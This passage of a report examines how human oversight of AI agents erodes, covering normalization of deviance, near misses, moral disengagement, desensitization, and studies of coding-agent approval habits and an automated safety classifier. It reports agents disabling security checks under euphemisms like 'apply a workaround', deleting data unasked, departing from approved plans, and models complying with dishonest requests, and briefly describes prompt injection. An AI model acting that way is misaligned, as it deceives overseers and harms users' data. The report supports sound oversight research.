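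Groups also have good reasons to relax rules, since early restrictions on a new agent may be stricter than necessary. A change is justified if somebody explicitly decided on it, based on evidence that could have counted against it, rather than letting the limit move through repetition. Formal approval is not enough without such evidence. NASA formally approved and documented its exceptions before the Challenger disaster.

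| | Evidence that could have counted against the change | Mainly the fact that nothing has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit decision** | Legitimate revision | Normalization with paperwork, which is closer to what happened at NASA |
| **No explicit decision** | Possibly sensible practice that nobody has written down | Drift through repetition |

A team might legitimately revise a limit by trying an agent on 500 deletions in a copy of its database, including 50 that the agent should refuse, and then allowing it to delete temporary files. The limit has moved through repetition if someone instead adds the delete command to the list of permitted actions because the team has approved it so often.

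### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not. People who count near misses as successes will find an uneventful outcome more reassuring than they should. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a manager whose decisions on a space mission led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

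In another experiment, people operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a severe storm was very likely. Everyone knew such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. In a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported that three-quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

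The rover's record seems to have made people more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it, which is closer to standard drift than to a misjudgement of the facts. Both groups still put the risk at 40% per storm. Someone who knew the rover had survived three storms might reasonably have suspected that this figure was too high, since a rover facing that risk would survive three only about 22% of the time.

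Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people underestimate future danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to an abstract that Schneier (2015) reproduced in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect. If an agent tries to delete a shared folder and fails only because the server is down, a team could log the event either as "no harm done" or as "nearly lost the folder".

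These experiments measured individuals' decisions over a short time. They support one step in Vaughan's account but do not show that groups gradually rewrite their rules.

### Gradual and abrupt change

The evidence that people accept misconduct more readily when it grows in small steps is much weaker. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported four experiments in which participants approved or rejected estimates of how much money was in a photographed jar of pennies. The jar always held about $10. In the abrupt condition, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. In the gradual condition, they rose by about 40 cents a round to the same level, and from the eleventh round on, both groups saw identical estimates.

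To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they believed it was within 10% of the truth. In most versions they earned 4% of any estimate they approved but risked a $5 penalty if a random check, made 10% of the time, found it too far off. The table gives the share of inflated estimates they approved.

| Experiment | Participants | Gradual | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: paid for approving | 76 | 52% | 24% |
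| 2: paid for approving | 74 | 43% | 12% |
| 3: paid for approving | 73 | 56% | 32% |
| 3: fixed payment | 75 | 31% | 16% |
| 4: paid for accuracy | 65 | 19% | 3% |

In the second experiment, participants then made their own estimates, which averaged $11.14 after the gradual climb and $10.23 after the jump. So even if the results are taken at face value, part of the effect may have come from a changed idea of what $10 in pennies looks like rather than from greater tolerance of cheating.

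These results are in doubt, however, so the percentages in the table are no basis for predicting how overseers will behave. In February 2025 Max Bazerman wrote in the Many Co-Authors entry for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original results, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. Many Co-Authors is a project in which researchers who published with Francesca Gino record who handled the data. They set it up after allegations of data falsification in other papers of hers, which she denies. Bazerman also wrote that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he never had access to the raw data.

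An experiment on people's own misconduct even found the reverse. Nils Köbis and colleagues had 86 students play the head of a construction company who could bribe a public official. Some could invite the official to a banquet and later on a private holiday, while others could offer the holiday at once. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* explains that the total cost was the same either way. Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* reports that the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher when students could offer the holiday at once. If 20% of the first group had committed severe bribery, for example, about 55% of the second group would have.

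This doesn't refute Vaughan, because a briber profits from the act, whereas an overseer usually judges what somebody else has done. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (Reeck, 2025) cites contrary work by Welsh and colleagues, suggesting that gradual change makes it easier for people to excuse their own dishonesty. It is still unknown whether small steps also make it easier for an overseer to accept worse conduct by an agent, and the evidence that they do comes mostly from histories of accidents.

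### What a quiet record proves

As noted earlier, 300 clean actions are still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. A simple formula gives the limit for a record of any length. Suppose each run of an agent has the same independent chance p of causing an incident. The chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

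(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 runs, this upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, so the bound is not a best guess.

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the exact formula, that record was compatible with a loss rate of up to about 12%. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5%. At that rate, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about 70% of the time, so the early record was very weak evidence about whether the risk was tolerable.

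Each further quiet run adds almost no evidence of safety. If a team is unsure whether the incident rate is 1% or 0.1% per run, a clean run shifts the odds toward the lower rate by less than 1%, because it is 99.0% likely at the higher rate and 99.9% likely at the lower one. It takes 300 clean runs to shift the odds about fifteenfold. A team that feels noticeably safer after each uneventful week is overreacting to the evidence.

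Suppose a team's agent has completed 300 jobs in six months without an incident, with a person approving any changes it proposed to customer records. The team now lets the agent make these changes without approval. Users of coding agents tend to take similar steps as they gain experience. Without the wait for approval, the agent can do 500 jobs a month. At the upper bound of 1%, the team should be prepared for five incidents a month.

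Even that figure may be too low. If the team would have noticed only half of all incidents, the bound doubles to 2%. If only 20 of the jobs involved deleting records, the bound for deletions is about 14%. If an update replaced the underlying model a month ago, only the last 50 or so jobs are good evidence about the current version, and the bound is about 6%.

A more basic problem is that the agent and the overseer produced the clean record together. Suppose the overseer refused nine of the 300 proposed changes, all for good reason. No incident followed, but the agent was wrong 3% of the time, and under the new permissions nobody will be there to refuse. The team should therefore look at the refusals and corrections before it counts the months without an incident. For any action that the agent could not propose under the old permissions, n is zero and the record sets no upper limit on the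 risk.

Waiting longer is impractical for serious harms. The team would need 30,000 clean jobs, or 50 years at the original pace, to bring the bound down to one in 10,000. Tests on a copy of the database, with cases chosen to provoke mistakes, could reveal much more in a week.

### Rehberger, Brandwine and the problem of hindsight

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's concept to the AI industry. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) quotes his argument that companies treat language model output as reliable when it is not, and drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Part of his concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. He writes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

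The 3/n bound doesn't cover attacks, because it assumes that future runs will resemble past ones. A year without incidents may only mean that nobody has tried to attack. But Rehberger's argument fits companies that once required human approval and let the requirement lapse better than it fits companies that never restricted their agents, which had a low standard from the start and so didn't depart from their own rules.

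Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, uses normalization of deviance to argue against relying on people to approve an agent's actions. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that he compares these people to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but misses a real emergency after weeks of false ones. He expects them to go from doing a good job to doing a poor one "pretty quickly". Both descriptions fit alert fatigue better than normalization of deviance, because they concern an individual's declining response, not a change in what the group permits.

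Amazon gives each agent its own identity, holds the person who deployed it responsible, and restricts it with fixed prohibitions, a maximum set of privileges and narrower permissions for each task. This reduces the number of approvals and so should reduce fatigue. But a team can widen the maximum set of privileges after a few months without incidents, so the drift may move from the approvals to the permissions unless written limits and outside reviewers limit it. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon also added human reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after an outage that involved advice an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

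The main objection to Vaughan's concept is that people mostly apply it in hindsight. She herself writes that the erosion seemed a clear signal of danger only after the accident. Every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, and NASA did halt flights for problems it recognised as serious, such as a cracked fuel duct. An investigator who works backwards from a disaster will nearly always find an anomaly that somebody had accepted. To know whether acceptance was a warning sign, the investigator would also have to count the accepted anomalies that never hurt anyone.

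The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is the best reply to this objection. Foam had broken off and struck shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept it before a strike destroyed Columbia. The investigation board found few differences between the organisational causes of the Challenger and Columbia accidents. But Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so its conclusion is not fully independent of her theory, and Columbia, too, came to attention because of a disaster. A stronger test would list every limit that many teams relaxed in a given year, sort the changes by the evidence behind them before anyone knew the outcomes, and then compare how many incidents followed in each group.

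## Moral disengagement and desensitization

An overseer can read a request closely, see that it would harm somebody and approve it anyway. Moral disengagement and desensitization are two possible reasons. Morally disengaged people reason away their part in a harm to avoid blaming themselves. In desensitization, repeated exposure to harmful content or conduct weakens the emotional or moral reaction itself.

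Suppose an agent that writes sales emails asks to search customers' private support messages for signs of money trouble. In March the overseer is appalled and refuses, but by September she approves such requests. If she has morally disengaged, she can give a reason, such as that the company chose the agent and is responsible for what the agent reads. She may have no reason if she has become desensitized, because the request no longer bothers her.

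A supervisor affected by moral disengagement or desensitization could still describe the agent's request accurately, which someone with approval fatigue often could not. Habituation to warnings also differs from both, because it weakens attention to the prompt rather than the reaction to the agent's proposed action. Both mechanisms can occur without a group whose norms have loosened, although colleagues can supply the excuses.

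### Bandura's eight mechanisms

The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement starts from the idea that people mostly keep to their moral standards because they would condemn themselves for breaking them. This self-condemnation is not automatic, and *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes eight ways people avoid it.

| Mechanism | What the person does | Possible example with an agent |
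|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy end | "The sooner this ships, the more patients it helps" |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a harmless name | Approving a "workaround" that turns off a security check |
| Advantageous comparison | Compares the harm with something worse | "A rushed contractor would have deleted more" |
| Displacement of responsibility | Attributes the decision to an authority | "The company approved this agent" |
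| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the decision over a group | "Two other people will look at it" |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores, minimizes or disbelieves the harm | "It's only a few records" |
| Dehumanization | Regards the victims as less than human | Rarely applies |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims responsible | "They should have kept a backup" |

People's standards can stay the same throughout. The overseer in the example might still sincerely say in September that nobody should search private messages for signs of money trouble. Her approvals count as standard drift, but asking about her principles would not reveal the drift.

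Displacement of responsibility is the easiest mechanism to imagine in an overseer. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told people to give somebody what they believed were painful electric shocks, and more of them obeyed fully when the authority seemed legitimate and was close by. An overseer can shift responsibility up to the employer who bought the agent and set its goals, or down to the agent that proposed the action and will carry it out. An overseer who shifts it down is more like a superior who authorizes a harm than a subordinate who follows orders. Bandura writes that such superiors often deliberately stay uninformed and avoid asking obvious questions. An overseer who approves a deletion without opening the log may therefore be avoiding confirmation of a problem they suspect, rather than complacently expecting to find nothing wrong.

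Bandura also distinguishes duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. A person can feel the duty strongly without feeling accountable at all. An overseer may take pride in clearing the queue on time and following the checklist, yet still feel that what the agent does to customers is somebody else's responsibility.

Dividing labour can diffuse responsibility. Once people each have a small, routine part of a job, they focus on doing it efficiently and stop asking whether the whole is right. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, people supervising a group of problem solvers chose harsher shocks when they set the level jointly than when each was personally responsible. Nobody actually received the shocks. An agent's proposed change often goes through several reviewers. If three reviewers would each catch 80% of bad changes, and their misses are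 independent, fewer than 1% get past all three. If each relies on the others and catches only 40%, about 22% get through, slightly more than the 20% that would get past one careful reviewer.

Euphemisms also contribute to moral disengagement. Bandura cites an experiment in which people behaved much more cruelly when aggressive acts had sanitized names. Overseers often read descriptions that the agent wrote of its own actions. For example, an agent might write "apply a workaround for the failing check" to describe a command that turns off the check protecting customer data.

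Overseers can easily minimize consequences when they see text about files and accounts but not the people who depend on them. In Milgram's experiments, full obedience fell from 65% when the victim was out of sight to 30% when participants had to force the victim's hand onto a shock plate. Bandura concludes that disengagement is easiest for intermediaries, who neither make the decision nor carry it out. Many overseers are in roughly this position, since a manager has decided what the agent is for and the agent does the work.

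The mechanisms of moral disengagement that concern victims fit the supervision of agents less well. An agent's bad actions mostly affect colleagues, customers or the overseer's own files, and an overseer can approve a careless deletion without despising the colleague it affects. Dehumanization might matter more if the agent deals with debtors, benefit claimants or suspected fraudsters. Moral justification also fits less well, because it needs a cause important enough to excuse the harm, and most office work lacks one.

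Another difficulty is that the excuse may be true. The security team may really have vetted the agent, and a contractor may really have made more mistakes. The overseer's reaction when the reason disappears is one clue to whether they were sincere. An overseer who honestly relied on a second reviewer will start checking again after learning that the reviewer has left, but one who was using the reviewer as an excuse will probably find another excuse.

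### Prison execution teams

In *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) tested the theory by comparing three groups of prison staff in three southern US states: execution teams, support teams who comfort the families of the victims and the condemned prisoner, and guards who have no part in executions. The Death Penalty Information Center reports nearly 250 interviews. According to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*, staff rated how far they agreed with 19 statements, for example that present-day executions minimize suffering.

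The execution teams were the most morally disengaged. They gave more moral, economic and security-related justifications, and more often denied personal responsibility and dehumanized the prisoners. The support teams rejected such reasoning more firmly than the uninvolved guards did.

Bandura's encyclopedia article on the study, *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, reports that the prisons divided the work into small tasks, with one member of the team strapping down the left leg, another the right leg, and another the head. It also reports that support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, which Bandura attributes to their hearing the victims' families describe the murders.

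The study was cross-sectional, comparing different people at one time, so the differences that look like drift could come from selection. Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers* reports that most of the 50 death-row staff Osofsky had interviewed by 2001 worked there by choice. People who already accepted the justifications may have been more willing to join an execution team.

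Selection could also explain the trend among support staff. Suppose 100 people join, half with a disengagement score of 2 out of 5 and half with a score of 4, so the average is 3. If 40 of the low scorers leave after a few executions, the average among those who remain rises to about 3.7, even though nobody's score has changed. Researchers would have to question people before their first execution and again later, including those who had left, to distinguish selection from a change in attitudes.

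Another problem is that many of the questionnaire's 19 statements seem to measure support for the death penalty. *Moral Disengagement in Legal Judgments* (Neal and Cramer, 2017) prints the statements and notes this overlap. One statement says that an execution is merciful compared with a murder. Someone who sincerely believes this has no standard against executions to disengage from. When Neal and Cramer gave the questionnaire to forensic psychologists, attitudes to the death penalty accounted for just over half of the variation in their scores. A separate sample of 301 people called for jury service averaged 3.3 out of 5, although few of them can ever have worked on an execution.

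Some evidence does come from before-and-after comparison. *Moral Disengagement*, a set of lecture notes on the evidence for the theory, describes a study by McAlister and colleagues which found that disengagement and support for military force both rose among Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This kind of reasoning can therefore become more common within a population, although a national shock has little in common with months of routine approvals.

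The interviews with executioners also show signs of desensitization. One said the job "just gets easier". Another had found the first execution upsetting but not the next two or three, and was troubled by the change: "It affected me that it didn't affect me." This person's reaction had faded, but they still thought they ought to have it. An overseer in that state might refuse a harmful action on principle without feeling anything about it.

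Others who did similar work moved the opposite way. NPR (2022) interviewed people from more than a dozen US states whose work had required them to witness executions, and none expressed support for the death penalty afterwards. Many had changed their views, often because the work had been too hard on them. People who regret such work may be more willing to talk to a reporter, just as people at ease with it may be more likely to stay on the team, so neither group can show what usually happens to people who start. *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars*, an analysis of earlier publications on execution teams, found that members come to understand and cope with their role differently over time, and that the procedures only partly protect them from stress.

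### Delegating dishonesty to AI

Experiments on delegation come closer to AI agents, but they involve much smaller wrongs. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people see the result of a die roll in private and earn one cent for each point they report. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns about 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a six earns 60.

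In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report for them, instructing it in one of three ways. Some specified the number to report for each possible roll. Others chose whether it would learn from example reports that were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The rest turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were very similar.

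| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through a machine, with explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through a machine, by choosing example reports | about 50% |
| Through a machine, by setting a goal | about 15% |

The researchers argue that people are reluctant to cheat because they don't like to see themselves as dishonest, and that vague instructions weaken this reluctance. A person who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie. In Bandura's terms, this combines displaced responsibility with a kind of euphemism. Explicit rules don't allow this vagueness, but honesty still fell by about 20 percentage points when people used them, which the researchers had not expected.

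A third study had 390 people write plain-language instructions for both a human and an AI model. They did not reliably request more cheating from the AI than from the human, but the AI was more likely to comply. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that 42% of human agents carried out fully dishonest requests, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. The human rates are less likely to have changed. Many people refused even though they would have earned a bonus for complying, and a manager who replaces such people with agents loses their refusals.

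The people who delegated differed from supervisors in that they stood to gain from the cheating, gave instructions only before the task began and never had to look at a false report. An overseer who answers permission prompts sees a particular action and must approve it, which is more like writing the explicit rules. On this evidence, a prompt that names the action plainly might preserve some of the moral discomfort even if the person reads it quickly. That discomfort probably drops when an overseer grants broad permission in advance, such as "do whatever gets the tests to pass", and later looks only at the result. Users of coding agents often both delegate and supervise, since they set the goal, benefit from the outcome and approve the steps.

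The experiments also don't measure drift, because each person took part only once. They show how the form of delegation changes behaviour at a given moment. It is not yet known whether people grow more comfortable with vague instructions after a hundred profitable tasks.

### Blame and felt responsibility

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, despite having had limited control over the failure. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447.

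The aftermath of the crash in Tempe fits her argument fairly well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She had been watching television, so the blame was partly deserved. But the company had removed important safeguards, and nobody else there faced charges.

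An overseer who knows of such cases may feel more responsible. In signal detection terms, misses then have worse consequences for the overseer personally, which should lower the criterion (c) and lead to more objections. This would counteract displacement and diffusion of responsibility.

The prospect of blame could also fail to improve oversight, or make it worse. Elish describes how other people assign blame, not what operators feel while they work. An overseer who expects blame may focus on being able to show that they followed procedure, and Bandura distinguishes this sense of duty from accountability for effects. An overseer who thinks the arrangement is unfair has a new excuse, that the company put them there only to take the blame. Blame also comes after a visible failure, perhaps years into the job, whereas an excuse is available at every approval. How to assign responsibility so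 that it does improve oversight is a question for countermeasure design.

### Repeated encounters with wrongdoing

The best experimental evidence for moral desensitization comes from people reading about wrongdoing, not taking part in it. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 people in total. Participants judged a misdeed less severely after reading the same description of it several times. In two of these experiments, ratings of how unethical the misdeed was fell by about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

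Those participants gave their ratings minutes after reading. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested whether the effect also occurs in daily life. For 15 days they sent news headlines to the phones of 607 American adults. Some were invented reports of corporate misconduct, including one about a flight attendant who slapped a crying baby. On day 16, participants rated eight of the invented headlines they had received and eight they had never seen.

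The average rating was 79.4 for the repeated headlines and 80.9 for the new ones. After adjusting for differences between people and between headlines, the researchers estimated the effect at 1.43 points. The standardized effect (d_z), which divides the average difference by how much that difference varies between people, was 0.12, about half of the 0.25 in the comparable laboratory experiments. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d_z of 0.12 means that only about 55% of people rated the repeated headlines more leniently. Random noise in the ratings pulls that figure towards 50%, so repetition may have made a somewhat larger share of people more lenient.

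Early repetitions mattered most. Ratings fell by about 0.8 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of views, or roughly 2.2 points between the first view and the sixteenth. If the same curve continued to a thousand views, which nobody has tested, the total drop would be only about 5.5 points. An overseer who sees the same kind of misconduct every day should therefore change mostly in the first weeks and never by much.

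Participants felt less angry about the repeated misdeeds. A statistical analysis linked most of the change in moral judgement to this loss of anger, and a smaller part to the misdeeds seeming less unusual. These links are correlations, so they support emotional desensitization without proving it. Pillai and colleagues add that people may become less angry because they rationalize what they read, which would make desensitization harder to distinguish from moral disengagement. Bandura's account of gradual disengagement also involves desensitization. In it, people do mildly harmful things with some discomfort, the discomfort fades with repetition, and they can then do worse.

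A small shift can matter in borderline cases. Suppose an overseer objects to any action that seems worse than 50 on the 100-point scale, and an agent's actions are spread evenly across the scale. If the overseer's ratings dropped by 1.43 points, they would stop objecting to about 1.4% of the actions, all close to the threshold, but would still object to everything that looked clearly wrong.

The result also may not apply to agent oversight at all. Participants saw identical wording each time, whereas an agent's bad actions differ in their details. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to hold for varied descriptions of the same misdeed but did not test this. Participants also had no decision to make about the headlines, and an overseer who has to decide may think harder about what is wrong with an action than someone who glances at a text message.

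### Content moderators

Content moderators review posts, images and videos for online platforms and decide what breaks the rules. Like overseeing AI agents, the work is high-volume and repetitive, and some moderators see violence or abuse every day for months. If exposure generally dulled people's reactions, moderators should be among the most desensitized workers.

Much of the evidence points to lasting distress instead. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence et al., 2024) surveyed moderators and found that those who saw distressing material more often also reported more psychological distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators in the United States who said the work had harmed their mental health.

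Like the execution study, the survey is limited because it compares different people at one time. But in the survey, selection probably makes the link between exposure and distress look weaker than it is. Moderators who can't bear the material are more likely to quit, so those who remain should be tougher on average than those who started. Heavily exposed moderators still report more distress, which makes it hard to claim that most people simply get used to the material.

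However, distress does not rule out desensitization. Emotional numbness is a common symptom of post-traumatic stress, and a moderator may sleep badly because of the work while reacting less to each new video. Researchers also cannot infer from either state how a moderator's decisions change. A distressed moderator might remove more borderline posts, or look away sooner and miss an important detail. To find out, a platform would need to have the same moderators judge the same posts in their first week and again after six months, then compare their decisions and reactions.

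Casey Newton reported in *The Trauma Floor* (The Verge, 2019) that some moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix had begun to believe the conspiracy theories they were reviewing. These are anecdotes, but the headline experiment suggests a possible mechanism. Participants rated false headlines they had seen before as more likely to be true than new false ones, at 51 out of 100 compared with 47. An overseer who reads an agent's justifications every day might likewise come to find them more convincing without learning anything that supports them.

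### How well the evidence transfers

Most of what agents do wrong is far milder than executions, electric shocks or videos of abuse. An agent might delete branches on a shared server, retry a command with the safety check switched off or edit a file outside its project. Few people are horrified by this even the first time. Desensitization weakens an emotional reaction, and an overseer who felt only mild irritation at the start has little reaction to weaken. Fatigue, complacency and loosened group norms are more likely explanations of why an overseer stops objecting to such faults.

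The objection is weaker against moral disengagement, because people can displace or diffuse responsibility for minor acts as well as terrible ones. The die-roll experiments found large effects when only a few cents were at stake. Mundane harms may be easier to excuse, because the victim is hard to picture and the damage seems small. An overseer who approves an unnecessary search of a customer database needs little excuse, and can point to the employer, the other reviewers or the agent's own description. There is still little evidence, for minor or serious harms, that such excuses accumulate over months.

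Desensitization is more plausible when the agent deals directly with people. Someone who supervises agents that collect debts, reject insurance claims or talk to users in distress may read hundreds of upsetting exchanges a week. The overseer's first reaction to these exchanges is strong and useful, because unease at how an agent treated a customer may prompt a second look. The moderators' experience suggests that some of these overseers will become numb and others will become ill.

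## Evidence from people who supervise AI agents

Studies of radar operators, drivers and prison staff can only suggest how people who supervise AI agents might change. Researchers have begun to study these supervisors directly, mostly software developers who use coding agents. The largest studies come from Anthropic, which can analyse millions of sessions but also sells the agent being studied.

### From approving to interrupting

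Claude Code users can let the agent run for a whole session without asking for approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users stopped it in around 9%. (A turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

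Anthropic interprets much of the rise in automatic approval as a change in how users supervise agents, from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The interruption rate is fairly weak support for this, because people who approve actions by hand can also object by refusing a permission prompt. If each turn contains two prompts and a user refuses 3% of them, that user refuses something in about 6% of turns, in addition to any interruptions. A user who switches to automatic approval no longer makes those refusals, and a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would not fully replace them.

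People also interrupted mostly for reasons unrelated to danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the common reasons did not include a separate category for stopping a dangerous action.

The study also compares accounts with different numbers of sessions rather than following the same people as they gain experience. It covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the others do, the share who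 approve automatically rises from 20% to 40% although nobody has changed. Newcomers may also not have found the setting yet, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time.

Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were less involved in harder tasks. They were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes mislabeled actions as having human involvement. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

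### A dangerous command among the prompts

Usage logs record how often people approve, but not how often they should have refused. For an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved.

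Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. As mentioned earlier, about 17% of those who encountered it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who encountered it after 50 or more prompts.

This is the most direct evidence of vigilance drift in people who supervise an agent, but the design leaves the drift's size and cause uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people and does not show that any one tester changed. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomized the timing. If it did not, the late group may have included more people who approve prompts quickly, because testers who read every prompt closely get through fewer of them. Anthropic also does not report how many testers were in each group. If 100 people saw the command late and five refused it, the true rate could be anywhere from about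 2% to 11%.

Testers also had little to lose, because the code was not theirs and they would not have lost any work by approving a bad command. People may read more carefully when a command could delete their own files. On the other hand, these testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. A command unrelated to the task may also have been easier to spot than a real agent's mistake.

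The published figures don't include refusals of harmless commands either, so they can't show whether sensitivity (d′) or the criterion (c) changed. The table assumes that testers refused 3% of harmless commands early in the session. The last three rows show three ways to reach the same 5%.

| What could have happened | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
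| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Late: testers wanted more evidence before refusing | 5% | 0.5% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Late: testers approved another 70% of prompts unread | 5% | 0.9% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Late: refusals of harmless commands did not change | 5% | 3% | 0.2 | 1.8 |

If the vendor kept a record of every answer, the thousands of harmless prompts in these sessions could narrow this down.

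Even if the whole decline is real, it accounts for few of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as the early group, about 179 would have refused the command instead of 143, and the number who let it through would have fallen by only 4%, from 910 to 874. Most of the early group also let it through, near the start of the session. Testers may have already had a habit of approving, not understood the command, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

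Anthropic ran the same commands through the automated classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), and its block rate did not depend on session length. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so having a person check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. If people and the classifier made unrelated errors, testers should have caught about 16 of those 116, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people too.

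The classifier's lead over people might be smaller when the danger is less obvious. In an earlier test, Anthropic ran it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%. The misses often involved judging whether something the user had said earlier amounted to permission. These cases don't allow a fair comparison with people, though, because the collection included only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards.

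Sessions from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would make its rate of serious harm look lower.

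### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic concludes that many users click through prompts by reflex.

The contrast rules out the idea that users simply accept whatever the agent shows them. Plans come up less often than prompts and describe the work in terms users can compare with what they wanted, whereas a prompt may show a line of code that means little without its context. Objecting to a plan also helps immediately, because the agent revises it before doing any work.

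However, rejecting a plan is usually a different judgement from refusing a dangerous command. Users may reject a safe plan for many reasons, such as a feature nobody needs. Unwanted plans are also probably far more common than dangerous commands, so users could be equally attentive to both and still reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands. To compare attention directly, researchers would have to hide the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a prompt for others.

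Some overseers say they prefer fewer, larger decisions. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. But approving a plan gives little protection if the agent then departs from it, which is a common complaint. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of Reddit posts, departures from the agreed or expected course made up 11.5% of the failures that users described.

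Many users also grant permissions in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which are nearly as broad, at another 43%. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

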